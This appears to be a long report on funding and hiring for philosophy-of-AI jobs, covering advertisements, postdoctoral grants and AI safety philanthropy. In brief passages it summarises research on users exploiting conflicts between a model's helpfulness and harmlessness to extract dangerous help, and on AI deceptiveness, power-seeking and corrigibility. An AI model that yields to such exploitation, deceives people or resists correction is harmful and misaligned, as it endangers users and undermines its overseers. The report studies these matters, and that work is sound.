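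There is also a second-hand example from Britain. In a comment on Lassiter's 2026 article, an anonymous "Grad Student" said a senior philosopher had told them his department was looking to hire because students wanted a course on philosophy and AI. Another commenter, "Ian", replied that this did not explain why nearly all the advertisements asked for research specialists. A philosopher can teach an undergraduate course on AI without having published on the subject.

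Ian's objection is good, but weaker than it looks. Research universities specify a research field for almost every permanent job, including those they create because a course is overcrowded. The teaching loads are consistent with a mixture of motives. A research-active hire at Michigan teaches four courses a year, from introductory classes to graduate seminars, so one or two of them might be a popular AI course. But if enrolment were the main reason for creating these jobs, more of them should be teaching posts. Of the 29 advertisements from fall 2026, only two had titles that clearly indicate a mainly teaching job, an assistant teaching professorship in AI and technology ethics and the non-tenure-track lectureship mentioned earlier. A third, for a lecturer, may also be for a mainly teaching job.

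A university that needs only teaching can hire for a fixed term. The University of Toronto's *Assistant Professor, Teaching Stream* covers the ethics and philosophy of information technology and AI. Despite the title, it is a fixed-term post that runs from July 2026 to June 2029. The philosophy department holds 51 percent of the appointment and the department of computer and mathematical sciences holds 49 percent.

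There is less evidence on research income. Nick Byrd, who got his tenure-track job without any AI publications, also received unsolicited requests to consult on federal AI proposals and to take on part of the work. Grants usually include a payment toward the university's overheads, so a dean has a financial interest in hiring people whom engineers want on their grant applications. But philosophy grants are small compared with engineering grants, and Byrd's experience alone cannot show that deans approve philosophy posts for this reason.

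Ian Olasov thought the hiring was "reactive to a fault", with departments making commitments of many years, or even decades, because a topic was in the news. A pseudonymous commenter, "sahpa", doubted that universities would make long-term plans for that reason alone, and thought it more likely that they had been watching the technology for years. Olasov said he was willing to change his mind, and sahpa claimed no inside knowledge. Michigan's timetable fits sahpa's view a little better, because its cluster appeared in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and involved four departments. A small college that adds a certificate within one semester would fit Olasov's view. Both kinds of decision probably contributed to the totals.

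David Wallace offered a different explanation that doesn't depend on administrators. He argued that hiring reflects both an issue's importance and how much room it leaves for interesting philosophical work. He considers nuclear war a more serious risk to civilization than AI, but its basic features have hardly changed in sixty years, and philosophers may already have made the easier contributions. AI is both important and new, which explains why philosophers want to work on it and why departments ask to hire them, although a dean would still have to approve the money.

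### Who got the jobs

Atoosa Kasirzadeh is an assistant professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, with a courtesy appointment in a software department. In an interview for the university's *Faculty Spotlight*, she describes two lines of research. One is on how policy and organizations can manage AI risks, including when small risks add up to a systemic one. The other is on alignment, particularly how to define and measure the human values that a system should respect. She trained in systems engineering and took a PhD in applied mathematics before turning to the philosophy of science and technology.

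Raphaël Millière is an associate professor at Oxford and a fellow of Jesus College. His 2025 article on "shallow" alignment won an American Philosophical Association prize, as Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reported in *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*. Millière argues that when companies train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the training can reinforce only superficial responses. Malicious users can exploit conflicts between these three norms, for example by making it look unhelpful to refuse a dangerous request. The prize committee praised his detailed knowledge of how developers train these models.

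Christian Tarsney is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. His Foresight Institute profile lists ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of AI as his interests. He studies, among other things, how to define properties of artificial agents such as deceptiveness, power-seeking and "corrigibility", which roughly means willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Before Toronto he held temporary research positions at Groningen, Oxford and the University of Texas at Austin. Donors who fund postdocs hope they will lead to faculty posts in this way.

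Daily Nous reported in 2026 that Kathleen Creel, an assistant professor of philosophy and computer science at Northeastern University, had moved to Michigan. She may have filled the cluster post, since the subject and timing fit, but that is a guess. Either way, her move added nobody to the field, and if Northeastern now advertises for a replacement, the PhilJobs total will include two advertisements for one additional job.

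Kasirzadeh, Millière and Tarsney all work on questions that belong to AI safety by any ordinary definition. Yet only one of the 29 fall advertisements mentioned safety in its specialization, and none mentioned alignment. Counts of advertisements understate how much safety research permanent posts support, because philosophers bring safety questions into jobs that departments describe as ethics or philosophy of AI, or do not describe as AI jobs at all. It is unclear by how much, since these philosophers are well known for their work on AI and are not a random sample of recent hires.

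For the same reason, they cannot show whether Brian Leiter was right to predict many weak appointments in Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026). Byrd's case supports the prediction in one respect, since he still hadn't published on AI by 2023, although he was teaching some of the topics and found the courses easy to prepare.

The history of bioethics is a reason to worry less. A commenter, "Chris", recalled that several leading figures in that field had trained in other fields. Norman Daniels, he thought, had written his dissertation on the history of non-Euclidean geometry, and Dan Wikler's was in the philosophy of language. "Harry" added that people who came straight from such PhDs had about six years to become experts in another subject and win tenure. On this view, a tenure-track job gives a good philosopher the time and incentive to learn the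 subject. Philosophers of AI can now also retrain in postdocs before they apply, such as those at Harvard and MIT, which the bioethicists could not do. But Harry's argument depends on the hire wanting to change fields.

In the 2026 discussion, an anonymous commenter, "adjunct US", advised job-seekers to "throw a bone" to AI in some of their publications, get the job, and then return to the research they prefer. The commenter noted that any AI teaching written into the contract would remain, and Gorm had made a similar point about bioethics. A university that advertises in AI ethics can count on the courses but has much less control over the research, which is probably more valuable to a donor interested in AI safety.

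Baylor has narrowed its pool of candidates further by declining to sponsor H-1B visas, the usual work visa for foreign academics in the United States. Many philosophers of AI work in Europe and Asia, so the restriction could matter more in this field than in one with plenty of American candidates.

### Who paid

The table covers eleven advertisements and four hires. For the hires, the third column gives the person's research or earlier field, because the sorting rule applies only to advertisements.

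| When | University | Field | Group | Who pays the salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by 2023 | Nick Byrd's employer | "Ethics of artificial intelligence" and related fields | Mixed | Unknown |
| September 2025 | University of Michigan | Open, for a post in philosophy of AI | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown; no funder named |
| October 2025 | University of Miami | "Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence" | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown; no funder named |
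| 2025 | Rice University | Open, with competence in ethics of technology and AI | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown |
| For August 2026 | University of South Carolina | Philosophy of AI | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown |
| For fall 2026 | Florida International University | "AI Ethics" | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown |
| For September 2026 | London School of Economics | Open, with a research connection to AI | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown |
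| For August or September 2026 | University of Hong Kong | "Ethics of AI, Philosophy" | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown |
| January 2026 | USC | Philosophy of AI | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown |
| August 2026 | Baylor University | Ethics of technology and AI | Ethics and philosophy | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Not identified | "AI Ethics or Safety" | Safety | Unknown |
| In post by 2026 | Carnegie Mellon University (Kasirzadeh) | AI governance and alignment | Hire | Unknown |
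| In post by 2026 | University of Oxford (Millière) | Alignment, interpretability, AI ethics | Hire | Unknown |
| In post by 2026 | University of Toronto (Tarsney) | Ethics, decision theory, philosophy of AI | Hire | Unknown |
| Moved in 2026 | University of Michigan (Creel) | Philosophy and computer science | Hire | Unknown |

Nobody has publicly identified who pays any of these fifteen salaries. Most of the rows date from 2025 and 2026, so they are little evidence of how universities paid for the AI posts they created around 2020.

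The universities most likely paid for most of these posts from their own budgets. Michigan and Miami published full job descriptions without naming a funder, whereas Exeter and King's College London named theirs when they recruited postdocs on grants. But the lack of a named funder is weaker evidence of university funding for a professorship than for a postdoc. Postdoc applicants need to know about a grant because it determines what they will work on and when the job ends, while an endowment makes little difference to an assistant professor's daily work.

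Job titles are another clue to who paid, since universities often name endowed posts after donors. In the same two PhilJobs snapshots, five advertisements for permanent or tenure-track posts outside AI had a person's name or the word "endowed" in the title, among them a chair in Catholic intellectual life and a professorship in ethics. None of the 29 AI advertisements did, which suggests that endowments were not paying for many of the AI jobs. But named chairs mostly go to senior people, and most of the AI jobs were open to assistant professors, so donors could be funding some of them without being named in the title.

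Searching advertisements for words like "grant" doesn't help identify who paid for a post either. USC lists grant funding among the factors that can affect a salary offer, alongside labour law and what colleagues earn. This seems to be standard wording for jobs across the university and is no evidence that a grant pays for the philosophy post.

Outside money can also support someone in a permanent post without funding the post itself. South Carolina's assistant professorship is a nine-month appointment, as is normal in the United States, where professors often use research grants to pay themselves for part of the summer. Millière holds an early career fellowship from AI2050, a philanthropic program covered in a later section. Such a fellowship can increase how much AI research a professor does, even when the university would have employed them anyway.

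Michigan comes closest to having created a post that would not otherwise exist, because it called its four AI positions new. The money for them may have come from the university's general funds, a gift or savings elsewhere. This report counts a post as additional only if it depended on a donor's or company's money. On the available evidence, none of the fifteen posts meets that test.

### Large gifts

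A large gift can create a permanent post directly by endowing a professorship, as at UNC-Chapel Hill. It can also fund an institute, with a building, a director, events and a few fellowships, which gives the university a reason to hire permanent staff who will use it. A gift of the second kind may never pay a professor's salary, so its influence on hiring is hard to measure, which is the main difficulty with the best-known gift in the field.

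In 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the American investment firm Blackstone, agreed to give Oxford £150 million for a new humanities centre that would also house an Institute for Ethics in AI. Much of the money was for the building. It is unconfirmed how many philosophy posts the gift paid for, or whether any of them were permanent. The institute's staff list doesn't settle this, because people on it may be paid from other sources. For example, the institute announced Millière's prize, but he also has a fellowship at Jesus College, and at Oxford the university and a college usually share an associate professor's pay. His salary could come from the university, the college, the gift, or some combination.

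Two Wallenberg family foundations in Sweden have paid since 2019 for a national research program on what AI means for people and society. It supports projects and doctoral students in the humanities and social sciences, so philosophers compete for the money with lawyers, historians and sociologists. The number of philosophy posts it has funded is unconfirmed. Such funding normally ends with the program, and a philosopher hired on it would get a permanent job only if a Swedish university agreed to take over the salary.

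## Postdoctoral posts paid for by research grants

Grants that last only a few years, like those from the Wallenberg foundations, suit postdocs much better than professorships. The funding is also easier to trace for postdocs, because advertisements for grant-funded posts often mention the grant, though not always who gave it.

### From award to end date

A professor first writes a proposal that includes a postdoc among its costs. If the funder agrees, it makes the award to the university and names the professor as investigator, the person responsible for the project. For example, the Sloan Foundation (2025), an American charity that supports scientific research, awarded New York University (NYU) $247,127 for a single postdoctoral fellowship in "Metascience & AI". The investigator is David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. Metascience is research on how science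 itself works. The fellowship focuses particularly on what the use of AI means for systematic reviews, which combine the results of many earlier studies.

The university then divides the money among budget lines. The salary is normally the largest, followed by the employer's contributions to pensions and health insurance, travel and research costs, and often a payment toward the university's overheads. The professor can offer the job only for as many months as the salary line will cover. Donors who fund named individuals budget in much the same way. In Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*, a call for research on whether AI systems could be conscious, three donors offered one to two years' salary plus research and travel support.

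Departments advertise these posts once the grant money is secure. New York University advertised for a *Post-Doctoral Associate/Research Scientist* on PhilJobs on 12 March 2025, well outside the usual fall season, and explained that "a recently acquired grant will fund these positions". There were up to three posts, in philosophy of AI and philosophy of mind. Applicants had until 30 March for full consideration, and the jobs began on 1 September.

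The successful applicant signs a contract with the university, not with the funder. Even an awarded grant doesn't guarantee the job. NYU, for example, made its posts conditional on "administrative and budgetary approval". It offered appointments of one or two years, "possibly renewable depending on funding".

These jobs end when the grant runs out. Exeter's post, for example, will end with its Leverhulme funding in August 2030. To keep a postdoc longer, the professor needs a new grant before the old one ends, and has to apply for it well in advance.

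Short contracts leave postdocs little time to publish before they apply for their next job. A postdoc who joined NYU for one year in September 2025 and wanted a professorship the following September would have had to apply within weeks of arriving, before publishing anything from the new project. A two-year contract allows a year of work before applications start.

### Who gave Chalmers the grants

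NYU advertised the posts as connected with grants to Chalmers for projects on artificial consciousness and related topics. The topics might include whether AI systems have minds, how to interpret their inner workings, and AI welfare (whether a system could have interests that people ought to respect). The department did not name the funder, and no funder has publicly said it supports the posts.

Sloan probably did not fund the advertised posts, although it gave Chalmers money for a postdoc in the same year. Its fellowship is about research methods, while the advertised posts are about minds. Its award is also too small to cover three postdocs for even one year. NYU paid $62,500 a year, and the AAUP's average figures for retirement and medical contributions add about $28,300, so three postdocs would cost about $272,000 for one year and $545,000 for two. Sloan's award could be one of several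 grants behind the advertisement, but the difference in subject makes it more likely that the award was for a separate job.

A better lead is Macroscopic Ventures, which may have paid for the Chalmers posts, though nobody has confirmed it. Granted AI, a commercial directory of funding opportunities, lists NYU's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness among Macroscopic's past recipients, and the center advertised the posts jointly with the philosophy department. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that funds research on digital sentience, cooperation between AI systems and AI safety, so the subject fits as well as the recipient. It gave away about $10 million in 2024 and was one of the three donors behind the Longview call. However, the directory is a second-hand source and gives no amount, date or project for the grant.

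If it did, the posts would be hard to classify, because a donor concerned with AI risk would be paying for jobs whose advertisement mentioned neither safety nor alignment. Under the sorting rule, the posts belong in the ethics and philosophy group regardless of who paid for them.

A grant on a relevant subject may not have paid for a job. Templeton World Charity Foundation gave $200,000 over the three years to April 2024 for *What do theories of consciousness predict about consciousness*, an NYU project on animals, infants and machines led by Claudia Passos Ferreira. That is about $66,700 a year, only slightly more than the salary of one NYU postdoc before benefits and other costs. The grant may have paid for a postdoc for part of the time, or for none at all. It ended more than a year before the Chalmers posts began, so it can't have funded them.

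New York University later advertised up to three posts again, in almost the same words, on the careers site of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, with a start in spring or fall 2026. These could be new jobs or another attempt to fill the first three. Because "up to three" sets no minimum, the two advertisements together could have produced anything from no postdocs to six.

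The advertised jobs were good for temporary posts because they involved no teaching. But they paid about 15 percent less than the average for an assistant professor at Middle Tennessee's peer universities, most of which are in cheaper places than New York. The "research scientist" version paid the same $62,500 and was for people who had finished their PhDs between five and ten years before the start date, so a philosopher nearly ten years past the doctorate could have taken one of these jobs for a single year.

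### What $247,127 buys

Sloan does not publish the length of its fellowship or a breakdown of the budget, but the grant would probably cover two years if the fellow earns what NYU's other postdocs in the area earn. Salary and benefits would cost about $90,800 a year, so two years would cost about $181,600 and leave $65,500. If the university charged 15 percent overhead on direct costs, about $33,000 would remain for travel, workshops and a pay rise.

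Three years would be tight, because the award would come to about $82,400 a year, leaving less than $20,000 a year beyond the salary for benefits and everything else. NYU could fund three years only if its benefit costs for postdocs were well below the AAUP average and it took little or no overhead. The best guess is therefore two years, with some money left for research.

If the same gift were invested as an endowment, the average payout of 4.9 percent would produce about $12,100 a year, less than a fifth of one postdoc's salary. A foundation with a quarter of a million dollars to spend on this question can therefore fund only a temporary philosophy post.

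### Public research money

Public funders pay for postdocs in two ways. The European Union's European Research Council (ERC) funds a researcher for up to five years to build a team, and the researcher then advertises for postdocs, much as Chalmers did. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, also EU-funded, require the postdoc to apply with a project and a university willing to act as host. The British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships in the United Kingdom work in a similar way. Because applicants to these schemes compete for the fellowship itself, the university may never advertise a vacancy.

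A count based on PhilJobs misses jobs on national sites. It will also miss most fellowships of this kind, however many go to philosophers of AI.

The clearest ERC example is at York, where Mike Stuart has a new project on the use of AI in science, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). ERC projects often employ postdocs, but it is unconfirmed whether this one does. York also has SAINTS, a doctoral training programme in safe AI. Its description includes the word "safe", unlike those of almost all the postdocs, but it trains PhD students and so adds no postdoctoral jobs.

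Stuart's project, Exeter's Leverhulme post and Sloan's fellowship all broadly concern what happens to science when machines do part of the work. Philosophers of science have long studied evidence and expertise, and a funder of scientific research has an obvious interest in the question whether or not it worries about AI catastrophe. Three projects are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that philosophers of AI can get grants for reasons that have little to do with AI safety.

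### University fellowships and teaching

Universities themselves also pay for postdocs, usually in return for teaching. In *Introducing our 2023-24 Postdoctoral Fellows*, Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society announced four fellows, two of them in Embedded Ethics. The center ran those two posts with the university's computer science department and its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The other two were a general ethicist and a philosopher of astronomy who works on the ethics of space exploration.

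One of the Embedded Ethics fellows, Daniel Webber, had just finished a PhD in moral theory at Pittsburgh. He had earlier earned a degree in computer science and worked briefly as a software developer. The other, Veronica Rivera, had a PhD in computational media and studied the harms people face on dating and gig-work platforms. Her field is often called online safety, so a careless search for "safety" would count her as an AI safety researcher. Her appointment shows that even an ethics center may give a post of this kind to someone who is not a philosopher.

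Stanford has not explained how the three partners divide the cost. The center is named after a family, which is weak evidence that a gift pays for the fellows. But a computer science department that wants ethics in its courses has a recurring need and can pay for a series of temporary fellows without an outside grant.

Teaching duties can help identify who pays for other posts. Lingnan University's Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre advertised for a postdoctoral fellow in February 2026. The fellow teaches two courses a year on a taught master's degree called Artificial Intelligence and the Future, supervises students' final projects, and applies for grants from Hong Kong's Research Grants Council and other funders. The university therefore probably pays the salary, perhaps from the master's fees. The contract runs for one year, renewable to three. PhilJobs still showed a deadline of 2 March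 in late April 2026, and Lingnan later moved it to 15 June, so the first round of applications had probably not filled the post.

Florida Atlantic University's *Postdoctoral Fellow* is a two-year job at its Center for the Future Mind, starting in August 2024. This post also mixes duties, as the fellow teaches one course a semester, such as AI ethics or introductory philosophy, and helps with the center's grants. Neither Florida Atlantic nor Lingnan named a funder. Some grants allow teaching, so the duties are only a clue to how the posts were funded.

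The University of Hong Kong has advertised for postdocs at its AI & Humanity Lab, which the philosopher Herman Cappelen directs. Its *Post-doctoral Fellow in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is for two years with a possible third, and candidates had to submit a project of up to five pages. The university then ran a near-identical notice, *postdoctoral fellow in philosophy of artificial intelligence*, and told people who had answered the first that they "need not re-apply". Both notices were very probably for the same vacancy, although a count of advertisements would include both.

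The other Hong Kong job is also in the philosophy of AI. The University of Hong Kong advertised it on 24 April 2026 as *Postdoctoral Fellow in Faculty of Arts*, with an initial term of two years, "subject to performance and funding". This wording suggests temporary money, but the university did not name a source. The fellow spends half their time on research and the other half running a journal, *Philosophy of AI*, with Cappelen and editors in the Netherlands and Germany. The job is easy to confuse with PhilJobs number 28705, because in late April 2026 the page for that number showed only a "Job not found" message above a general list that began with the Hong Kong post.

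### Eleven postdocs compared

The table lists these posts and four mentioned earlier: Exeter's, Oxford's, the Dalal Family fellowship and the postdoc in Embedded EthiCS. Each row is a job or a set of jobs that the same host advertised or announced together. The two NYU advertisements share a row, as do the two for the Hong Kong lab. Stanford's posts are unsorted because the sorting rule applies to advertisements, and only the announcement of the fellows is known. Sloan's fellowship is sorted by the foundation's description of the grant.

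| Start or year | Host | Length | AOS or subject | Funder | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Stanford, Embedded Ethics (two posts) | Unconfirmed | Ethics in computing | Unconfirmed; joint with two other Stanford units | Unsorted |
| August 2024 | Florida Atlantic University | Two years | Philosophy of AI, mind, logic and several other fields | Unknown | Mixed |
| September 2025, then 2026 | New York University (up to three posts each time) | One or two years | Philosophy of mind, philosophy of AI | Grants to Chalmers; funder unknown | Ethics and philosophy |
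| 2025 | NYU, metascience fellowship | Probably two years | Metascience and AI | Sloan Foundation | Ethics and philosophy |
| 2025 | University of Hong Kong, AI & Humanity Lab | Two years, possibly three | Open; philosophy of AI in the title | Unknown | Ethics and philosophy |
| October 2025 | University of Oxford | Three years | AI and theoretical philosophy | Unknown | Ethics and philosophy |
| August 2026 | Lingnan University | Up to three years | Ethics of AI | Unknown; probably the university | Ethics and philosophy |
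| 2026 | University of Hong Kong, Faculty of Arts | Two years | Philosophy of AI or a neighbouring area | Unknown | Ethics and philosophy |
| September 2026 | University of Exeter | Four years | Open; project on autonomous AI scientists | Leverhulme Trust | Ethics and philosophy |
| 2026 | Host not identified, Dalal Family fellowship | Unconfirmed | AI ethics | Very probably a family gift | Ethics and philosophy |
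| 2026 | Host not identified, Embedded EthiCS | Unconfirmed | Fields include "AI Safety & Governance" | Unknown | Safety |

The table's earliest row is from 2023, so it can't show whether the mix of funders has changed since 2020. It also leaves out the posts at the University of Texas at Austin and the 2023 fellows of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, because AI safety donors funded them and they belong with the material on those donors.

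### How many name AI safety

Of the eleven posts in the table, only the postdoc in Embedded EthiCS lists safety, and safety was only one of its fields. PhilJobs' list for late April 2026 is a small check on this. It included five postdoctoral or research jobs with AI as a specialization or competence, none of which mentioned safety or alignment. Two of the five, at Lingnan and the University of Hong Kong, are already in the table. The other three were a postdoc in AI in the arts and humanities, a research officer's post with philosophy of AI among its fields, and a postdoc in the history or philosophy of physics that welcomed experience with AI. Adding these three to the table makes one safety post in fourteen.

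The sample is small and not random. Even if one in five AI postdocs named safety, a random list of five would include none that did about a third of the time. King's College London also had a postdoc in technical AI safety, but that job was in informatics.

The wording rule probably misses some safety work here, as it does for professorships. A safety researcher could have applied to NYU to work on interpretability. Lingnan's post is at a center for the study of catastrophic risk, where a philosopher working on the dangers of advanced AI would fit in. But Lingnan asked for someone in the ethics of AI, "broadly understood", which could also have included a specialist in privacy.

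### Whether donors drive these jobs

Some of these posts clearly depended on outside money. Sloan gave its award for a fellowship, Leverhulme's grant pays for Exeter's project, and NYU told applicants that a new grant would pay for the Chalmers posts. These jobs meet the test for an additional post, which none of the fifteen permanent posts did. It is very unlikely that NYU would have hired up to three researchers with no teaching duties in the middle of March without the grant. Another funder might have paid if the first had refused, but a university seldom pays for such a post from its own budget.

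This evidence supports the claim that philanthropy creates postdocs, provided that "philanthropy" includes research charities with no special interest in AI risk. It is much weaker evidence for the narrower claim that AI safety donors are responsible for the growth of AI jobs in philosophy. Sloan and Leverhulme fund research across many disciplines, and of the eleven rows only the Chalmers posts have even a tentative link to a donor concerned with AI risk. Stanford's and Lingnan's jobs also show that universities create AI postdocs when they need people to teach courses.

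Eight of the eleven rows have no identified funder, so the opposite view is still possible. Donors focused on AI safety could be paying for several of these posts, since a center may receive a general gift and spend it on fellows without naming the donor in the advertisement. Oxford's institute and the Hong Kong lab could both work this way. The table shows no public money, mostly because of where European universities advertise and how fellowship schemes work. A better test would be to search the ERC's and the Marie Curie scheme's lists of awards for philosophy projects on AI, and then ask the hosts whom they employed.

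Lassiter's market-wide figures can't settle the matter, because they may combine postdocs with temporary teaching jobs, which universities mostly pay for themselves.

### Where the holders went next

Few hosts announce what their postdocs do next, and many of these jobs began too recently for anyone to have left. NYU's hires from the Chalmers advertisements and their later jobs are unconfirmed. Two careers can be traced through PhilPeople, a directory where philosophers keep their own profiles.

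Webber moved from Embedded Ethics to another temporary post at Stanford, a postdoctoral fellowship in its Program for Civic, Liberal, and Global Education. According to PhilPeople, he still works mainly on moral theory and has a "burgeoning" interest in the ethics of AI. The Embedded Ethics fellowship seems to have given him that interest without changing his main subject.

The other philosopher took a PhD at the University of Texas at Austin in 2023, held a postdoc at MIT and is now an assistant professor at Oakland University in Michigan, according to PhilPeople. The profile lists technology ethics and aesthetics as specializations but does not include who paid for the MIT post. Christian Tarsney also held three temporary research jobs before his post at Toronto.

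Two of these three philosophers now have faculty posts, which is encouraging but weak evidence of the usual odds. People who find permanent work are more likely to keep a profile up to date, and those who leave philosophy often disappear from such directories. Hosts could quite easily provide a fair success rate by publishing the next job of every postdoc they have employed, including those who left the field.

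## Philanthropic grants for AI safety that reached philosophers

Job advertisements rarely name a donor, so AI safety money is easier to trace by starting with the donors. Two of the best-known are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity, according to Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, largely on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, so the same grant can be listed under Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving.

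Most of the grants that can be traced to philosophers went to people who already had university jobs. The largest, at the University of Texas at Austin, may be the main exception.

### The Texas awards

The philosopher Christian Tarsney and the computer scientist Brad Knox led a project in Texas on AI safety research and field-building. On Open Philanthropy's recommendation, the university received $885,000 for it, spread over two years, according to Good Ventures. Field-building means drawing more people into a subject, for example through talks, workshops and fellowships. The award dates from December 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin — AI Safety Research*, an unofficial copy of the funder's records.

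The gift very probably supports the AI+Human Objectives Initiative (AHOI), which Knox helps to lead. According to the initiative's website, UT Austin's *The AI+Human Objectives Initiative*, Open Philanthropy has supported its research and other activities. AHOI organises talks and brings together researchers from across the university who want advanced AI to serve human goals. Wolman (2025) reports in *Cross-Cutting Edge* that Knox also wants it to connect ordinary academic research with the part of the AI safety movement influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many AI safety donors belong to the effective altruism movement or sympathise with it.

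Knox's research shows why a computer scientist might want philosophers involved. Many AI systems must infer what people want from their behavior. A news feed may treat a click as a sign that the reader values the story, but the reader may have clicked out of temptation or without knowing what the story contained. Knox argues that designers often adopt the most common psychological model in their field with little thought to its accuracy. Philosophers who study rational choice have long disagreed about how far people's choices reveal their values.

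On 17 November 2025 UT Austin announced on its *Cross-Cutting Themes* page that AHOI had received a grant from Coefficient Giving for work on AI alignment. The amount is unconfirmed, and the grant may not have been new money.

There are three reasons to think it was. Universities don't usually announce a gift eleven months late. The initiative's leaders had also changed, since the notice names Knox, the linguist Kyle Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman, but not Tarsney. And AHOI's website still uses the name Open Philanthropy, which suggests that the funder supported the initiative before changing its name.

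But a week after the announcement, Wolman listed a Coefficient Giving grant among Knox's achievements of the past year and described AHOI as a two-year initiative within that grant. That fits the December 2024 gift, which was also for two years. A second award seems slightly more likely than a late announcement of the first, but until the university or the funder gives an amount, adding the two together risks counting the same money twice.

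### Who the Texas money could have employed

Neither the university nor the funder has named any post that the money paid for. AHOI's website lists 13 faculty members, four of them in philosophy: Tarsney, Lederman, Josh Dever and Mark Budolfson, who also belongs to the geography department. The grant does not necessarily pay the people listed. Most are professors whom the university would employ anyway, and the list is not fully up to date, because it still includes Tarsney, who is now at Toronto.

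The grant's two leaders are the people it most likely paid. Tarsney held a temporary research position in Texas, so his salary probably came from time-limited funding. Knox is a research associate professor, a title that American universities usually give to people whose pay depends largely on grants. If the grant paid part of both salaries, it kept a philosopher in AI safety research between temporary jobs and a faculty post. But Tarsney may have come to Texas on other funding and led this project while he was there.

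Open Philanthropy generally limits a university's overhead to 10 percent of direct costs. If Texas took the full 10 percent, about $804,500 of the gift would be left. A postdoc at New York University costs about $181,600 for two years, including benefits. At that rate, the gift could have paid for four postdocs, with about $78,000 left for events and travel. Philosophy could have had at most four, since Knox's side of the project would have needed staff too.

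The only postdocs known to have worked alongside Knox were two fellows who joined Good Systems, a university research programme on ethical AI, in September 2024. The programme already included Knox's alignment work. One fellow was in the School of Information and the other in journalism and media. They shouldn't count toward the December gift, because they arrived before it and neither was in the philosophy department.

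The philosophy department also advertised a tenure-track job around this time. The PhilJobs listing, *Professor (rank open)*, was for a specialist in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to start in fall 2025. Such a person would fit well into AHOI, but the job has no known link to the grant. On the usual hiring calendar, the search had probably begun before the December award.

Good Ventures also lists a larger grant to Texas, $1,650,000 over three years, for computer scientist Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity (how hard problems are for computers to solve). That is $550,000 a year, compared with $442,500 for the project that Tarsney and Knox led together. Aaronson is also one of AHOI's 13 faculty members, so a search for AI safety money at Texas finds both grants, but only the smaller one had a philosopher among its leaders.

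### Grants to develop a course

In 2022 and 2023 Open Philanthropy also paid academics to create university courses on subjects it cared about, including AI alignment, biological and other catastrophic risks, effective altruism, and longtermism, roughly the view that people should give significant weight to the long-term consequences of what they do. Under the published terms, applicants had to send only a one-page outline, a short reading list, a budget and a CV, and they could change the course later as long as it stayed on the proposed topic. Open Philanthropy encouraged critical approaches and preferred courses that would attract many students.

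The money could pay for summer salary, teaching buyouts, graduate student assistants and guest speakers (up to $10,000). A teaching buyout is a payment to the university that releases a professor from teaching one of their usual courses. The department may then hire a temporary lecturer to teach it, so a buyout can pay another philosopher for a term, though people wouldn't usually call that an AI job.

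Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $58,141 to the University of Illinois for the philosopher Ben Levinstein to develop "Computation and Humanity's Future", a course covering AI alignment and other topics where computer science and philosophy meet. The grant was larger than the $30,000 to $50,000 or so that Open Philanthropy expected to give mid-career academics.

Princeton received $27,555 in September 2022 for Adam Elga and Calvin Baker to create an undergraduate seminar, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development*. The seminar was on longtermism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and the future of humanity. AI was probably one of its topics but was not in the title.

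The grant to the University of Washington was the smallest of the three. Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development* lists $15,524, awarded in July 2022 for Jared Moore to develop a course on the philosophy of AI. Moore's department is unconfirmed, so the grant may not have gone to a philosopher. It would have covered less than two months' pay for an assistant professor of philosophy on an average salary, which is about $8,100 a month over nine months.

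The three grants total $101,220, almost exactly the yearly cost of one average assistant professor. The funder got three new courses and hoped that each instructor would teach the course at least three times, though it didn't require this. A professor hired for a year might teach four courses. If the instructors did repeat their courses, the grants were a cheap way to get teaching done, because the universities were already paying the instructors' salaries.

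It is less clear that the courses depended on the grants. In its call, Open Philanthropy listed several existing courses that it would gladly have funded, among them Hilary Greaves's on the foundations of effective altruism, Peter Singer's on effective altruism and Jeff Sanford Russell's "The End of the World". All three are philosophers who created their courses without a grant from this program, and philosophers who care about these subjects do sometimes teach them without extra funding. But a junior lecturer has much less freedom than Singer to choose what to teach, and may need a buyout to find the time.

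Richard Yetter Chappell proposed something close to this kind of grant when he asked why universities didn't help their existing ethicists learn about AI. If Gorm was right that administrators refuse a new post when someone can already cover the topic, a course grant could make a new post less likely. It could also make one more likely, if the course fills up and the dean decides the department needs another teacher. No evidence has appeared of either outcome at Illinois, Princeton or Washington.

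Open Philanthropy ran the same scheme for other disciplines. In August 2023 it awarded $31,773 to Daniel Brown, a computer scientist (*University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*), which was more than Princeton or Washington received but much less than Illinois. Philosophers evidently did not do badly in this program. But of the three courses in or near philosophy, only Levinstein's was described as covering alignment, so even money from an AI safety donor went partly to wider subjects.

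### Research time, a workshop and fellowships

Open Philanthropy also recommended $80,000 to Illinois for Levinstein's own research on AI alignment, which brings the total for him to $138,141. How Illinois spent the money is unconfirmed, but it would not have covered a postdoc for a full year at New York University's rates. The most likely uses are summer salary, teaching buyouts, travel and a student assistant.

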